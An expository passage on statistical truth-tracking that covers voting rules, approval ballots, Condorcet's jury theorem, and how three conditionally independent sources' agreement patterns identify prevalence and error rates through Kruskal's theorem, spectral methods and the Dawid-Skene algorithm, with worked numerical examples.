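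Plurality voting, which ranks alternatives by how often they come first, is far worse at recovering the full ranking. The true favourite comes first most often, and each step down the true ranking multiplies that frequency by (1−p)/p. With a hundred alternatives and p = 0.6, either of the bottom two comes first in fewer than one vote in 10¹⁷, so first-place counts give almost no evidence about their order. The number of votes plurality needs grows exponentially with the number of alternatives, while the Borda count, which gives points for every position, needs only polynomially many. Plurality does much better when the aim is only to find the correct alternative.

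Each noise model has its own maximum likelihood rule, so whether the Kemeny rule is best depends on whether Condorcet's model holds. But the Kemeny rule recovers the true ranking from unlimited votes under a wider range of models. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that every rule based on pairwise majorities does so as long as a vote becomes less probable the more pairs it gets wrong.

### Approval ballots

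An approval ballot lets people mark every alternative they think might be correct. Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021), in *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*, suppose that one alternative is correct and that a ballot is less probable the further it is from the ballot that names only that alternative. If distance is the number of alternatives on which the two ballots differ, the maximum likelihood rule is ordinary approval voting, which selects the alternative with the most approvals. If distance is instead that number divided by the number of alternatives on at least one of the two ballots, the maximum likelihood rule gives each approval a weight of 1 divided by the number of alternatives on the voter's ballot. Suppose two voters approve only a, and three others approve b and c, b and d, and b and e. Ordinary approval voting selects b by 3 to 2, but the weighted rule selects a by 2 to 1.5.

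In a third model, each voter has their own accuracy p, which is both the probability of approving the correct alternative and the probability of leaving out any given wrong one. With m alternatives, the expected number of approvals is (m−1) − (m−2)p, so Allouche and colleagues can estimate a voter's accuracy from the size of the ballot alone. With six alternatives, a voter who approves two has an estimated accuracy of 0.75. Approving three gives an estimate of 0.5, and the ballot gets no weight. Approving four gives an estimate of 0.25, so the ballot counts against the alternatives on it.

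They tested these rules on three collections of questions in which people identified animals, textures or languages. In all three, alternatives on smaller ballots were more likely to be correct. Weighting by 1 over ballot size was slightly more accurate than ordinary approval voting, especially with few voters. The rule with individual accuracies was clearly better for animals and languages but not for textures, perhaps because a single ballot gives a poor estimate of accuracy. The approach fails if people hide their uncertainty, or if confident non-experts outnumber hesitant experts.

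Recovering a full ranking from approval ballots is harder. According to a 2017 result by Caragiannis and Evi Micha, cited by Allouche and colleagues, it takes exponentially many ballots if every voter must approve the same number of alternatives, but polynomially many if that number varies at random.

### Are voters better than chance?

The votes on a single question can't show that the voters are better than chance, just as the source that said yes 70% of the time gave no evidence about the answer. The size of the minority can't show this either. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows that in large independent panels with an average accuracy above 1/2, the share of dissenters approaches 1 minus that average. A 40% minority therefore implies an average accuracy of 0.6, but only if we already know that the average is above 1/2. Rankings have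 the same problem, because votes scattered around the order a, b, c with p = 0.6 have exactly the same distribution as votes scattered around c, b, a with p = 0.4.

Romaniega Sancho asks how likely Condorcet's conclusion is before anyone has evidence about the voters. He draws each voter's accuracy independently from a distribution with a mean of 1/2, such as the uniform distribution from 0 to 1. The conclusion then fails with probability 1. Differences between voters make the expected surplus of correct votes vary by an amount proportional to √n. The number of correct votes also varies by chance by a similar amount, so the expected surplus does not keep growing relative to this chance variation. With the uniform distribution, only about 3.5% of large groups have a majority that is right more than 90% of the time, and the same share have a majority that is wrong more than 90% of the time.

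This result depends on the mean being exactly 1/2. If it is even slightly higher, Condorcet's conclusion holds with probability 1, and if it is slightly lower, large majorities are almost certain to be wrong. The result also depends on drawing each voter's accuracy separately. If all voters share one unknown accuracy, with every value equally likely, the conclusion holds with probability 1/2. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that real voters are incompetent, but it shows that knowing nothing about voters gives no reason to trust a majority.

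One defence of the premise is that rational people who knew they were usually wrong would reverse their votes and so do better than chance. Romaniega Sancho replies that people would have to know they were usually wrong and be willing to vote against their own opinion, whereas experiments generally find that people overestimate how often they are right.

Another defence appeals to people's general record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are plausibly right more often than wrong across all the questions they judge, but not within some narrower classes, such as trials in which a witness seems honest but is lying. An observer can't tell from a good general record which kind of question the group is facing. Discussion before the vote may raise accuracy by giving everyone more evidence, but it can also spread misleading evidence or the views of a bad opinion leader.

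With a different voting rule, a much weaker premise can be enough. Romaniega Sancho gives every voter a weight of at least 1 and more competent voters a larger weight, with competence measured with some random error. If the weights favour competence strongly and accurately enough, the group almost surely finds the right answer as its size grows without limit, even when most voters are worse than chance, provided that some fixed share of voters is better than chance. But someone must first measure the voters' competence, and can't do so from their votes on the question at hand.

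## Recovering unknown error rates from three independent sources

We can infer how competent voters are from their reports on many cases, but not from their votes on a single question. If three conditionally independent sources judge the same large collection of claims, the pattern of their agreements and disagreements determines the share of true claims and the error rates of all three sources, except that it doesn't show which of the two states is "true" and which is "false". Nobody has to verify any of the claims. The usual alternative is to calibrate a source on cases whose state is already known. Nötzel and Swetly object that this only moves the problem back a step, because someone must have found out those states by some other means.

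Counting equations and unknowns as before, but for n sources, suggests why three is the right number. The reports of n yes-or-no sources supply 2ⁿ − 1 independent numbers, and there are 2n + 1 unknowns, so both counts are 7 when n = 3.

| Sources | Independent numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

### One source: disagreement that never ends

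Someone with a single source of unknown reliability can still apply Bayes' theorem, but they need a prior opinion about the reliability as well as about the state. Acemoglu and colleagues work out what happens when such a source answers one fixed question an unlimited number of times. If the long-run share of yes is ρ, the observer's final odds that the answer is yes are

initial odds × (prior density of ρ if the answer is yes) / (prior density of ρ if the answer is no)

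Both densities describe what the observer expected before any reports arrived. If the observer thought every share was possible in both states, the ratio is neither zero nor infinite, so the observer never becomes certain. Two observers with different expectations will almost always end up with different probabilities, even if they see the same reports.

In a version of their example, two observers hear reports from the same source. The first is 99% sure that the source's accuracy is between 0.69 and 0.71, whichever answer is true. The second is 99% sure that it is between 0.79 and 0.81. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all values from 0 to 1. The first observer initially gives yes a probability of 1/3, and the second gives it 2/3. If the source says yes 70% of the time, the first observer's probability rises to 0.9996. The second's stays at 2/3, because the second considers that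 share equally unlikely under either answer. If the source says yes 80% of the time, the second becomes almost certain of yes and the first stays at 1/3.

Before the first report, each observer is about 99% sure of learning the answer and equally sure that the other will not. Each remains nearly certain that they will disagree by at least 1/3, even as the 1% doubt and the width of the two ranges shrink to zero and the ranges move together. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for every model in which observers know the error rates, a very slight change can produce lasting disagreement. By contrast, according to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), observers who are completely sure of the error rates come to agree whenever the state is identified.

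Whether a small doubt has this effect depends on the shape of its probability density. In one family of models that Acemoglu and colleagues analyse, disagreement persists if the density falls off polynomially away from the expected accuracy, as in a Pareto distribution, but not if it falls off exponentially, as in a normal distribution. Observers whose beliefs are close to the standard model may agree for a long time before their opinions diverge, so agreement after many reports doesn't guarantee agreement in the limit.

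### Two sources: a continuous range of worlds

Moving from one question to many claims, and adding a second source, makes correlations available. Suppose that we code each yes as +1 and each no as −1. The covariance of two sources is then the average product of their reports minus the product of their averages. Let b be the share of true claims minus the share of false ones, which is 0.2 in the running example, and let π be a source's balanced accuracy. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, build on a result by Parisi and colleagues that for conditionally independent sources i and j

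covariance = (1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)

The covariance for A and B is 0.96 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.336. The observer sees only this product, so a more accurate A with a less accurate B can give the same covariance, and so can a different prevalence.

The reports of A and B therefore fit many worlds besides those in which A or B never errs. Even if the observer knows that both sources are better than chance, every prevalence from 36% to 82% is possible. At 36%, both sources err only on false claims, and at 82%, they err only on true ones. Having A and B judge more claims doesn't narrow the range.

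We also can't tell from two sources' reports whether the sources are conditionally independent. Nötzel and Swetly showed that practically any joint distribution of the reports could have come from independent sources, so no pattern of agreement would be strong evidence against independence.

### The three-source theorem

Suppose there are L possible states, each occurring in some share of the cases, and at least three sources that each choose among L possible reports. Nötzel and Swetly proved that if the sources are independent given the state and every error matrix is invertible, the distribution of reports determines the share of each state and every error matrix, up to swapping the states' labels. There are exactly L! solutions, one for each way of assigning the L labels to the states, so two states give two solutions and three states give six.

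The sources can be very poor. A yes-or-no source with a balanced accuracy of 0.5001 satisfies the theorem, although sampling error would make it nearly useless in practice.

One way to prove the theorem uses eigenvectors. Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, says that people have rediscovered this idea many times over half a century. In a 1954 paper, the statistician T. W. Anderson credited it to unpublished notes by Paul Lazarsfeld. Nötzel and Swetly's proof uses orthogonal matrices instead.

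The argument starts with the joint reports of A and B, first for all claims and then for only those that C calls true. Every figure is a share of all claims.

| | All claims: B yes | All claims: B no | C yes: B yes | C yes: B no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes | 0.456 | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.098 |
| A no | 0.144 | 0.236 | 0.072 | 0.098 |

Let J be the two-by-two table for all claims and K the one for claims that C calls true. Let M be A's error matrix, with one column for each state: (0.9, 0.1) for true claims and (0.2, 0.8) for false ones. Let N be the same matrix for B. Because the sources are conditionally independent, both tables are products of matrices:

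J = M × diag(0.6, 0.4) × Nᵀ

K = M × diag(0.6 × 0.7, 0.4 × 0.4) × Nᵀ

Here diag(x, y) is a matrix with x and y on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns exchanged. Restricting the collection to claims that C accepts only changes the weights of the two states, because C accepts 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones. If we multiply K by the inverse of J, the prevalence and B's error matrix cancel:

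K × J⁻¹ = M × diag(0.7, 0.4) × M⁻¹

The observer can calculate the left side from the reports alone:

| | |
|---|---|
| 0.709 | −0.077 |
| 0.034 | 0.391 |

An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its *eigenvalue*. The equation implies that the eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns of A's error matrix. For example, multiplying the matrix by (0.9, 0.1) gives (0.63, 0.07), which is 0.7 times the original vector. An eigenvector can have any length, but A's report probabilities in each state must sum to 1, which fixes the length. The eigenvalues, 0.7 and 0.4, are the probabilities that C says yes to a true claim and to a false one.

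Exchanging A and B in the calculation gives B's error matrix. The Rogan-Gladen correction then gives the prevalence from A's share of yes reports. The claims that C rejects give another matrix with the same eigenvectors but eigenvalues 0.3 and 0.6. If C could give more than two different reports, each would supply another matrix with these eigenvectors, which helps when two states have the same eigenvalue in one of the matrices.

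The argument uses each assumption. If A or B had a balanced accuracy of 0.5, or if every claim were true, J would have no inverse. If C had a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the two eigenvalues would be equal and every nonzero vector would be an eigenvector, so C would add nothing to what the observer learns from A and B. Without conditional independence, the tables would not factor in this way.

With more than two states, Rhodes's version of the argument needs invertible error matrices only for A and B. C's reports need only have a different distribution in each state. For example, C could be a yes-or-no source in a problem with ten states, provided that its probability of saying yes is different in each state.

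### Recovering the rates from covariances

For yes-or-no reports, Jaffe and colleagues obtain the same answer without inverting a matrix. Parisi and colleagues had used the covariances to rank sources, and Jaffe and colleagues extend this work to recover each source's sensitivity and specificity.

If yes counts as +1 and no as −1, the average reports of A, B and C are 0.24, 0.2 and 0.16. A and B agree on 69.2% of claims and disagree on 30.8%, so the average product of their reports is 0.692 − 0.308 = 0.384. Subtracting the product of their averages, 0.24 × 0.2, gives their covariance, 0.336. The covariance is 0.2016 for A and C and 0.144 for B and C.

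Let v be √(1 − b²) × (2π − 1) for each source. The covariance of any two sources is then the product of their values of v. Multiplying A's two covariances and dividing by the third removes B and C:

v² for A = 0.336 × 0.2016 / 0.144 = 0.4704

Taking the positive square root gives v = 0.686 for A, and the same method gives 0.490 for B and 0.294 for C. These values rank the sources correctly, but they don't give the balanced accuracies, because b is still unknown.

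The missing information is in the *triple moment*, which is the average over all claims of

(A's report − 0.24) × (B's report − 0.2) × (C's report − 0.16)

In the running example it is −0.04032. For conditionally independent sources, Jaffe and colleagues show that it equals −2b(1 − b²) times the product of the three values of 2π − 1. The triple moment is therefore zero if true and false claims are equally common, and otherwise it reflects how unequal they are. Dividing it by the product of the three values of v, which is 0.0988, leaves a number that depends only on b:

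α = −0.04032 / 0.0988 = −0.408

b = −α / √(4 + α²) = 0.2

The prevalence is (1 + b)/2 = 0.6. Each source's error rates then follow from its average report μ and its value of v. For A they are

sensitivity = ½ × (1 + μ + v√((1 − b)/(1 + b))) = ½ × (1 + 0.24 + 0.56) = 0.9

specificity = ½ × (1 − μ + v√((1 + b)/(1 − b))) = ½ × (1 − 0.24 + 0.84) = 0.8

The same formulas return 0.8 and 0.7 for B, and 0.7 and 0.6 for C.

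The covariance formulas hold if each pair of sources is conditionally independent, but the triple-moment formula requires all three to be jointly conditionally independent. Someone who already knows the prevalence, as epidemiologists sometimes do, can calculate the error rates from the averages and covariances without the triple moment, once they have settled the sign of v.

With three sources, all seven observed numbers are needed to find the seven unknowns, so none is left to test the assumptions. Some failures of the assumptions still produce impossible results, such as a negative v² or a sensitivity above 1. But errors that the sources share can also produce plausible but wrong rates. With a fourth source, there are six more equations than unknowns, so the observer can check whether different sets of three sources give the same prevalence.

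### Choosing between the mirror solutions

The calculation used the positive square root for v. If all three values of v are negative instead, the covariances are the same, but α becomes +0.408 and b becomes −0.2. This second world fits the reports exactly as well as the first.

| | First solution | Mirror solution |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A: sensitivity, specificity | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.1 |
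| B: sensitivity, specificity | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| C: sensitivity, specificity | 0.7, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.3 |

This is label swapping, in which the claims that are true in one solution are false in the other. Each sensitivity in the mirror solution is therefore 1 minus the original specificity, and each specificity is 1 minus the original sensitivity. The eigenvector argument has this ambiguity because nothing indicates which eigenvector belongs to the true claims.

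The choice between the two solutions affects the verdict on every claim. A claim that all three sources accept is true with probability 0.97 in the first solution and 0.03 in the mirror solution. Even with unlimited data, a Bayesian observer's odds between the two solutions equal the ratio of the prior densities the observer gave them. The result depends on prior opinion, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' example, but here the same choice between two solutions applies to every claim in the collection.

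Jaffe and colleagues choose between the two solutions as Parisi and colleagues did, by assuming that most sources are better than chance. In the running example, this selects the first solution, in which all three sources are better than chance, over the mirror solution, in which none is. Two sources have a positive covariance if they are on the same side of chance and a negative one if they are on opposite sides, so if some sources are usually wrong, the signs of the covariances sort the sources into two groups. If only C were worse than chance, for example, its covariances with A and B would be negative, but the covariance between A and B would still be positive. The assumption would then imply that A and B are the sources that are better than chance, because they outnumber C. It would select the wrong solution for a collection of trick questions that mislead most of the sources.

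Knowing the prevalence, even roughly, can also show which solution is correct. An observer who knows that most claims are true can reject the mirror solution, in which only 40% are. Nötzel and Swetly apply the same idea to any number of states by ordering them from most to least common. This works only if the states differ in frequency and the observer knows their order. If exactly half of all claims are true, both solutions have the same prevalence, so an observer who knows it exactly still can't tell which error rates are correct.

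The observer can also rule out the mirror solution by knowing only that one source, A, is better than chance, because A's balanced accuracy in that solution is 0.15. The observer needn't know how good A is, or anything about B and C. With more than two states, "better than chance" is too vague, but the observer can assign all the labels if one source is known to have the correct report as its most probable report in every state. Each column of that source's recovered error matrix then belongs to the state whose report is most probable in that column.

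### Kruskal's condition

The three-source theorem requires every error matrix to be invertible, which is stricter than necessary when there are many states. Joseph Kruskal proved a more general theorem in 1977, originally for statistical models in psychology. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) restates it for sources that report on a hidden state.

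The theorem uses what is now called the *Kruskal rank* of an error matrix. This is the largest number k such that the source's report distributions in any k states are linearly independent. Distributions are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others, where weights can be negative. If a source's reports have the same distribution in two states, its Kruskal rank is 1. If the distribution is different in every state, the rank is at least 2. With r states, the rank can be at most r.

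Suppose three conditionally independent sources have Kruskal ranks I₁, I₂ and I₃, and every state occurs. The distribution of reports determines the prevalences and all three error matrices, up to label swapping, if

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

With two states, the ranks must sum to at least 6, and no rank can exceed 2, so each source must have a rank of 2. For yes-or-no sources, this means that no source can have a balanced accuracy of 0.5. With three states, the ranks must sum to at least 8, so one source can have a rank of 2 if the other two have a rank of 3.

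The source from the earlier three-state example has an error matrix with columns (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for true claims, (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) for false ones and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for undecidable ones, which gives it a Kruskal rank of 3. Suppose another source can't recognise undecidable claims and treats each one as true or false with equal probability. Its last column is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the average of the other two, so its error matrix isn't invertible and has a Kruskal rank of 2. Two sources of the first kind and one of the second still satisfy Kruskal's condition. With five states, three sources whose error matrices have Kruskal rank 4 are enough, although none of these matrices is invertible.

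Kruskal's theorem already implies that three independent sources are enough under Nötzel and Swetly's conditions, though they believed they were the first to ask how many the problem requires. With r states, three invertible matrices have ranks that sum to 3r, which meets the theorem's requirement of at least 2r + 2 whenever r ≥ 2.

Rhodes proves Kruskal's theorem by reducing it to the eigenvector argument. He multiplies the table of reports by matrices that cancel the contributions of selected states. This leaves a smaller problem in which, for each of two sources, the report distributions for the remaining states are linearly independent. He notes that Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary in general. Other mathematicians have found a condition that is stricter for one source and looser for the other two. When Rhodes wrote, nobody had a complete description of the cases with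 a unique solution.

Without this theory, a problem with many states can still be partly solved by splitting it into several yes-or-no problems, such as "true" against everything else. Jaffe and colleagues do this to estimate how common each state is and how often each source recognises it. They also prove that the averages and covariances from all such splits are generally not enough to recover the complete error matrices.

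Another weakness of the method is that merging states can destroy conditional independence. Suppose 60% of the claims that aren't true are false and 40% are undecidable, and two independent sources both have the error matrix from the three-state example. Each source calls 16% of these claims true, so if the sources were independent within the merged group, both would call 2.56% of them true. The actual figure is 2.8%, because each source is more likely to say "true" about a false claim than about an undecidable one. The discrepancy disappears only if at least one of the sources is equally likely to say "true" about false and undecidable claims.

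### Generic identifiability

An observer who doesn't know the error matrices can't check their Kruskal ranks in advance. Allman and colleagues instead ask whether the condition holds for almost all possible matrices. A model is *generically identifiable* if the worlds that the reports fail to determine form a set of measure zero. A world drawn from any continuous distribution then has probability zero of being one of them. For three yes-or-no sources and two states, the exceptions include every world in which at least one source has a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5.

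A source with κ possible reports almost always has the largest Kruskal rank that its size allows, which is the smaller of r and κ. Three sources with κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃ possible reports are therefore generically sufficient for r states if

min(r, κ₁) + min(r, κ₂) + min(r, κ₃) ≥ 2r + 2

For example, three sources that each choose among four answers can almost always identify a model with five states. Three yes-or-no sources satisfy the condition only for two states, since the left side can't exceed 6.

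More yes-or-no sources make more states possible. Allman and colleagues divide the sources into three groups and treat the pattern of reports within each group as a single report. Two yes-or-no sources together have four possible reports, and three have eight. With four states, five sources can form groups of two, two and one, for which the sum is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, exactly the number required. In general, r states are generically identifiable from

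2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1

yes-or-no sources, where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up. The number of sources grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, because each additional source doubles the number of patterns.

Guaranteeing identifiability without exceptions takes more sources. *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (2018) studies sources that separate the states. A yes-or-no source does this if its probability of saying yes is different in every state. The paper finds a sharp threshold for how many such sources guarantee identifiability. Kruskal's theorem implies that 2r − 1 are always enough. Any r − 1 such sources together have Kruskal rank r, so two groups of that size and one further source of rank 2 give the required sum of 2r + 2.

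| States | Fewest yes-or-no sources that counting equations allows | Enough for almost all error rates | Enough for all sources that separate the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| 16 | 7 | 9 | 31 |
| 100 | 11 | 15 | 199 |

The formula of Allman and colleagues gives a number of sources that is sufficient but may not be the smallest possible. *On the identifiability of binary Segre products* (2011) describes this formula as the best bound known until then and improves on it for more than five yes-or-no sources.

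These results apply when the number of states is known. They also hold if the observer fixes the prevalences in advance, for example by assuming that all states are equally common. Allman and colleagues had to prove this separately, because the worlds with any given set of prevalences form a set of measure zero, so all of them could have been exceptions.

Generic identifiability explains why a widely used method works. Statisticians had known for decades that models with several hidden states and many yes-or-no observations are not strictly identifiable, yet biologists got sensible results using them to classify bacteria. Allman and colleagues consider generic identifiability sufficient for data analysis in general because the exceptions are so rare.

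This reassurance assumes that error rates vary continuously and have no tendency to fall on the exceptional values. That assumption is reasonable for bacterial tests, but some sources are exceptional by design. A judge that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5, and a source whose reports are too coarse may have identical error rates in two states. Worlds close to an exception are identifiable, but estimating them can take a very large number of cases.

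### Why counting equations is not enough

The statistician Leo Goodman found a model with fewer unknowns than equations that still has infinitely many solutions. It has three states and four yes-or-no sources. Each source has a probability of saying yes in each state, which makes 12 unknowns, and the prevalences of the states add two more, for a total of 14. The 16 possible patterns of reports have 15 independent probabilities, which give 15 equations. Allman and colleagues point out that the distributions this model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions. Almost every one of these distributions therefore comes from a continuous family of values for the 14 unknowns.

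The two dimensions are missing because the model restricts the sixteen shares in two ways. If the sources are A, B, C and D, the shares form a four-by-four table, with the joint reports of A and B as rows and those of C and D as columns. Each state contributes a table in which every row is a multiple of the same row. The full table is the sum of three such tables, so its rank is at most 3 and its determinant must be zero. Using A and C for the rows and B and D for the columns arranges the same shares in a different table, whose determinant must also be zero. These two separate restrictions on the 15 free shares leave at most 13 dimensions.

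No amount of data from these four sources can therefore determine the prevalences and error rates together, even though the sources are conditionally independent and may all be informative. Adding a fifth yes-or-no source makes this possible for almost all error rates.

Allman and colleagues warn that even when the dimensions match, a model with r states can have a finite number of solutions greater than r!, the number that label swapping accounts for. The extra solutions would differ in their error rates no matter how the states were renamed. Kruskal's condition rules out both these extra solutions and continuous families of solutions like Goodman's.

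## Estimating reliability from a finite set of reports

The solution for three sources uses the exact share of claims with each pattern of reports. A finite set of reports gives only approximate shares, which makes the estimated prevalence and error rates less accurate. Practical methods must also handle more than three sources, whose reports rarely fit any single set of error rates exactly.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

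The standard method comes from medical records, in which different observers may record the same fact differently. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, look for the prevalence and error matrices that make the observed reports most probable. If the states were known, counting would give the error matrices, and if the error matrices were known, Bayes' theorem would give the probability of each state. The algorithm alternates between the two:

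1. Label every case, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate the prevalence and the error matrices by counting, as if the labels were correct.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the posterior probability of each state for every case.
4. Return to step 2, but count a case with a posterior of 0.75 as three-quarters of a true claim and one-quarter of a false one. Continue until the estimates stop changing.

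The table applies these steps to the running example, using exact shares so that sampling error does not affect the comparison. Each pair of numbers is a sensitivity and a specificity.

| | Prevalence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.626 | 0.885, 0.824 | 0.843, 0.807 | 0.770, 0.738 |
| After one reweighting | 0.630 | 0.865, 0.797 | 0.815, 0.765 | 0.724, 0.664 |
| After three reweightings | 0.630 | 0.863, 0.793 | 0.803, 0.745 | 0.701, 0.626 |
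| True values | 0.600 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.6 |

Majority labels make B and C look more reliable than they are, because each source's own vote helps decide the label. The first reweighting removes much of this error, but progress then slows, and Dawid and Skene describe the algorithm as "slow but sure". The third reweighting changes the estimated prevalence by only about 0.05 percentage points, although the estimate is still three points too high.

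### How the starting point affects the result

No round lowers the probability of the observed reports, but the algorithm can stop at a *local maximum*, where no small change in the estimates improves the fit although a distant set of estimates would fit better. If every claim starts with the same probability of being true, each source's estimated sensitivity equals its share of yes reports, and its estimated specificity equals its share of no reports. All the sources then seem uninformative, so the probabilities never change. Starting with the minority's answer to each claim, instead of the majority's, leads towards the mirror solution.

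An example in Li and colleagues' survey shows how much can depend on the first labels. Three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians. Sources 2 and 3 agree on Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt. Source 1 agrees with Source 2 only on Washington and with Source 3 only on Obama, and all three differ on Gandhi. In the survey's table, truth discovery adopts all of Source 2's answers, so it correctly places Obama's birth in Hawaii, although the other two sources say Kenya.

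The reports alone cannot justify this choice, because swapping Sources 2 and 3 leaves the pattern of agreement unchanged. Suppose an algorithm starts from majority answers, breaks the tie over Gandhi at random, and weights each source by log(p/(1−p)), where p is its estimated accuracy. If it picks Source 2's answer for Gandhi, the estimates for Sources 1, 2 and 3 are 2/6, 5/6 and 4/6, and the weighted vote adopts all of Source 2's answers. If it picks Source 3's answer, the vote adopts all of Source 3's answers, including Kenya for Obama and Maryland for Washington. Either way, the favoured source's estimated accuracy becomes 1, so further rounds change nothing.

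### Ranking sources by their covariances

Parisi and colleagues use the covariances between sources, so they don't need starting labels. The matrix below shows the covariances from the running example, rounded to three decimals.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.470 | 0.336 | 0.202 |
| B | 0.336 | 0.240 | 0.144 |
| C | 0.202 | 0.144 | 0.086 |

Every row is a multiple of (7, 5, 3), so the matrix has rank one and (7, 5, 3) is its main eigenvector. These numbers are proportional to each source's 2π − 1, where π is balanced accuracy, so sorting them ranks the sources. Only the off-diagonal entries are observable covariances. A source's own variance (0.942 for A) includes the random part of its errors, which makes it too large to fit the rank-one pattern, so the method must estimate the diagonal from the other entries.

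The logarithm of each covariance is a sum of two terms, one for each source, so this step only requires solving linear equations. Thirty-three sources have 528 covariances and only 33 unknown terms. Parisi and colleagues find the terms that fit best, fill in the diagonal and calculate the eigenvector. To choose the eigenvector's sign, they assume most sources are better than chance.

They also use the eigenvector's entries as voting weights. This approximates the best weights when all sources are close to chance, but it can lose information when some are much better. With weights of 7, 5 and 3, for example, any two sources outvote the third, so the weighted vote is the same as a simple majority. Jaffe and colleagues instead calculate the weights from the estimated sensitivities and specificities. If these estimates match the true rates, the weights give the best possible rule, which is slightly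 more accurate than a majority vote in the running example.

In one simulation, Parisi and colleagues generated 100 independent sources with balanced accuracies between 0.3 and 0.8 and had them judge 600 cases. The most accurate source had the largest eigenvector entry in at least 80% of runs and was among the top five in over 99%. In another version, 33 of the 100 sources formed a cartel that reported on a target unrelated to the truth. The iterative algorithm sometimes stopped at a poor local maximum when it started from majority labels, but was much more reliable with the spectral starting point.

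They then trained 33 machine-learning programs on each of 17 real datasets. The starting point made little difference where the programs' errors were nearly independent, but the spectral start avoided some very poor results where many programs were close to chance. Across all the datasets, the spectral start's median balanced accuracy was at least as high as the majority start's, even when many programs made identical errors.

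### Guarantees and results on real data

Jaffe and colleagues prove that the errors in their estimates of the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. No method can make the error in the prevalence shrink faster, because even counting the true claims in a random sample of n verified answers gives an error of the same order. On 19,000 recordings that ten programs classified as gamma rays or background, their weighted vote was about 2% more accurate on average than Parisi and colleagues' method, and more accurate in all 30 repetitions.

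Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, use a spectral method to choose a starting point for the Dawid-Skene algorithm. They divide the sources into three groups, average the reports within each group, and treat the groups as three sources. The spectral method estimates the groups' error matrices and then those of the individual sources. If there are enough sources and cases, a single round of the Dawid-Skene algorithm starting from these estimates labels every case correctly with high probability. It also estimates the error matrices at the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof assumes conditional independence and requires that each group, on average, choose the correct label more often than any particular wrong one.

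The table gives the percentage of cases that each method labelled wrongly on five collections of labels from paid online workers.

| Task | Cases | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene from majority labels | Dawid-Skene from spectral estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 108 | 24.1 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Whether one text implies another | 800 | 10.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Document quality | 19,033 | 34.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
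| Dog breeds | 807 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 16.9 |
| Relevance of search results | 2,665 | 26.9 | 15.7 | 15.9 |

Estimating the workers' reliability helped in every task, but replacing the majority vote as the starting point made little difference. Replacing it mainly protects against cases such as Parisi and colleagues' cartel. Some methods with theoretical guarantees did worse than a majority vote. One mislabelled 49% of the text pairs, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to idealised assumptions that the data don't meet.

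### How many cases are enough?

A rate of 1/√n does not say how large the error is for a given n. In the running example, the covariance of B and C is 0.144. By Parisi and colleagues' formula for sampling variance, its standard error is 0.097 with 100 claims and 0.0097 with 10,000. The closed-form solution for A's balanced accuracy divides by this covariance. If the other covariances are exact and this one is a standard error too high or too low, the estimates of A's balanced accuracy, which is really 0.85, are:

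| Claims | Covariance one standard error too high | Covariance one standard error too low |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.77 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

A balanced accuracy of 1.11 is impossible. With 100 claims, the estimated covariance also has about a 7% probability of being negative, which would make it seem that one of B and C does better than chance and the other does worse.

The prevalence is harder to estimate because it depends on the triple moment, which is only −0.040. With 100 claims, the standard error of the estimated triple moment is about 0.09, more than twice its magnitude. With 10,000 claims, the estimated prevalence still has a standard error of roughly two percentage points, compared with half a point if someone had verified all 10,000.

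A better algorithm can't remove this uncertainty. For three yes-or-no sources, the closed-form solution reproduces the observed shares exactly. If its values all lie between 0 and 1, it is therefore also the maximum likelihood estimate, which the Dawid-Skene algorithm is designed to find.

Sources near chance need far more data, because the covariance of two sources is proportional to the product of their distances from chance. Suppose half of all claims are true and every source has the same accuracy in both states. Estimating the covariance of two such sources with a standard error of 10% requires:

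| Balanced accuracy of both sources | Covariance | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1,500 |
| 0.55 | 0.01 | 1 million |
| 0.51 | 0.0004 | 625 million |

When both sources are already weak, halving their distance from chance multiplies the required number of cases by about 16. With verified answers, measuring a source's distance from chance to the same relative precision would take only about four times as many cases.

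A very common or very rare state has a similar effect. If 99% of claims were true, the covariance of B and C would fall from 0.144 to 0.006, and estimating it with the same relative precision would take about 350 times as many claims. Jaffe and colleagues warn that their formulas become unstable when nearly all cases have the same state.

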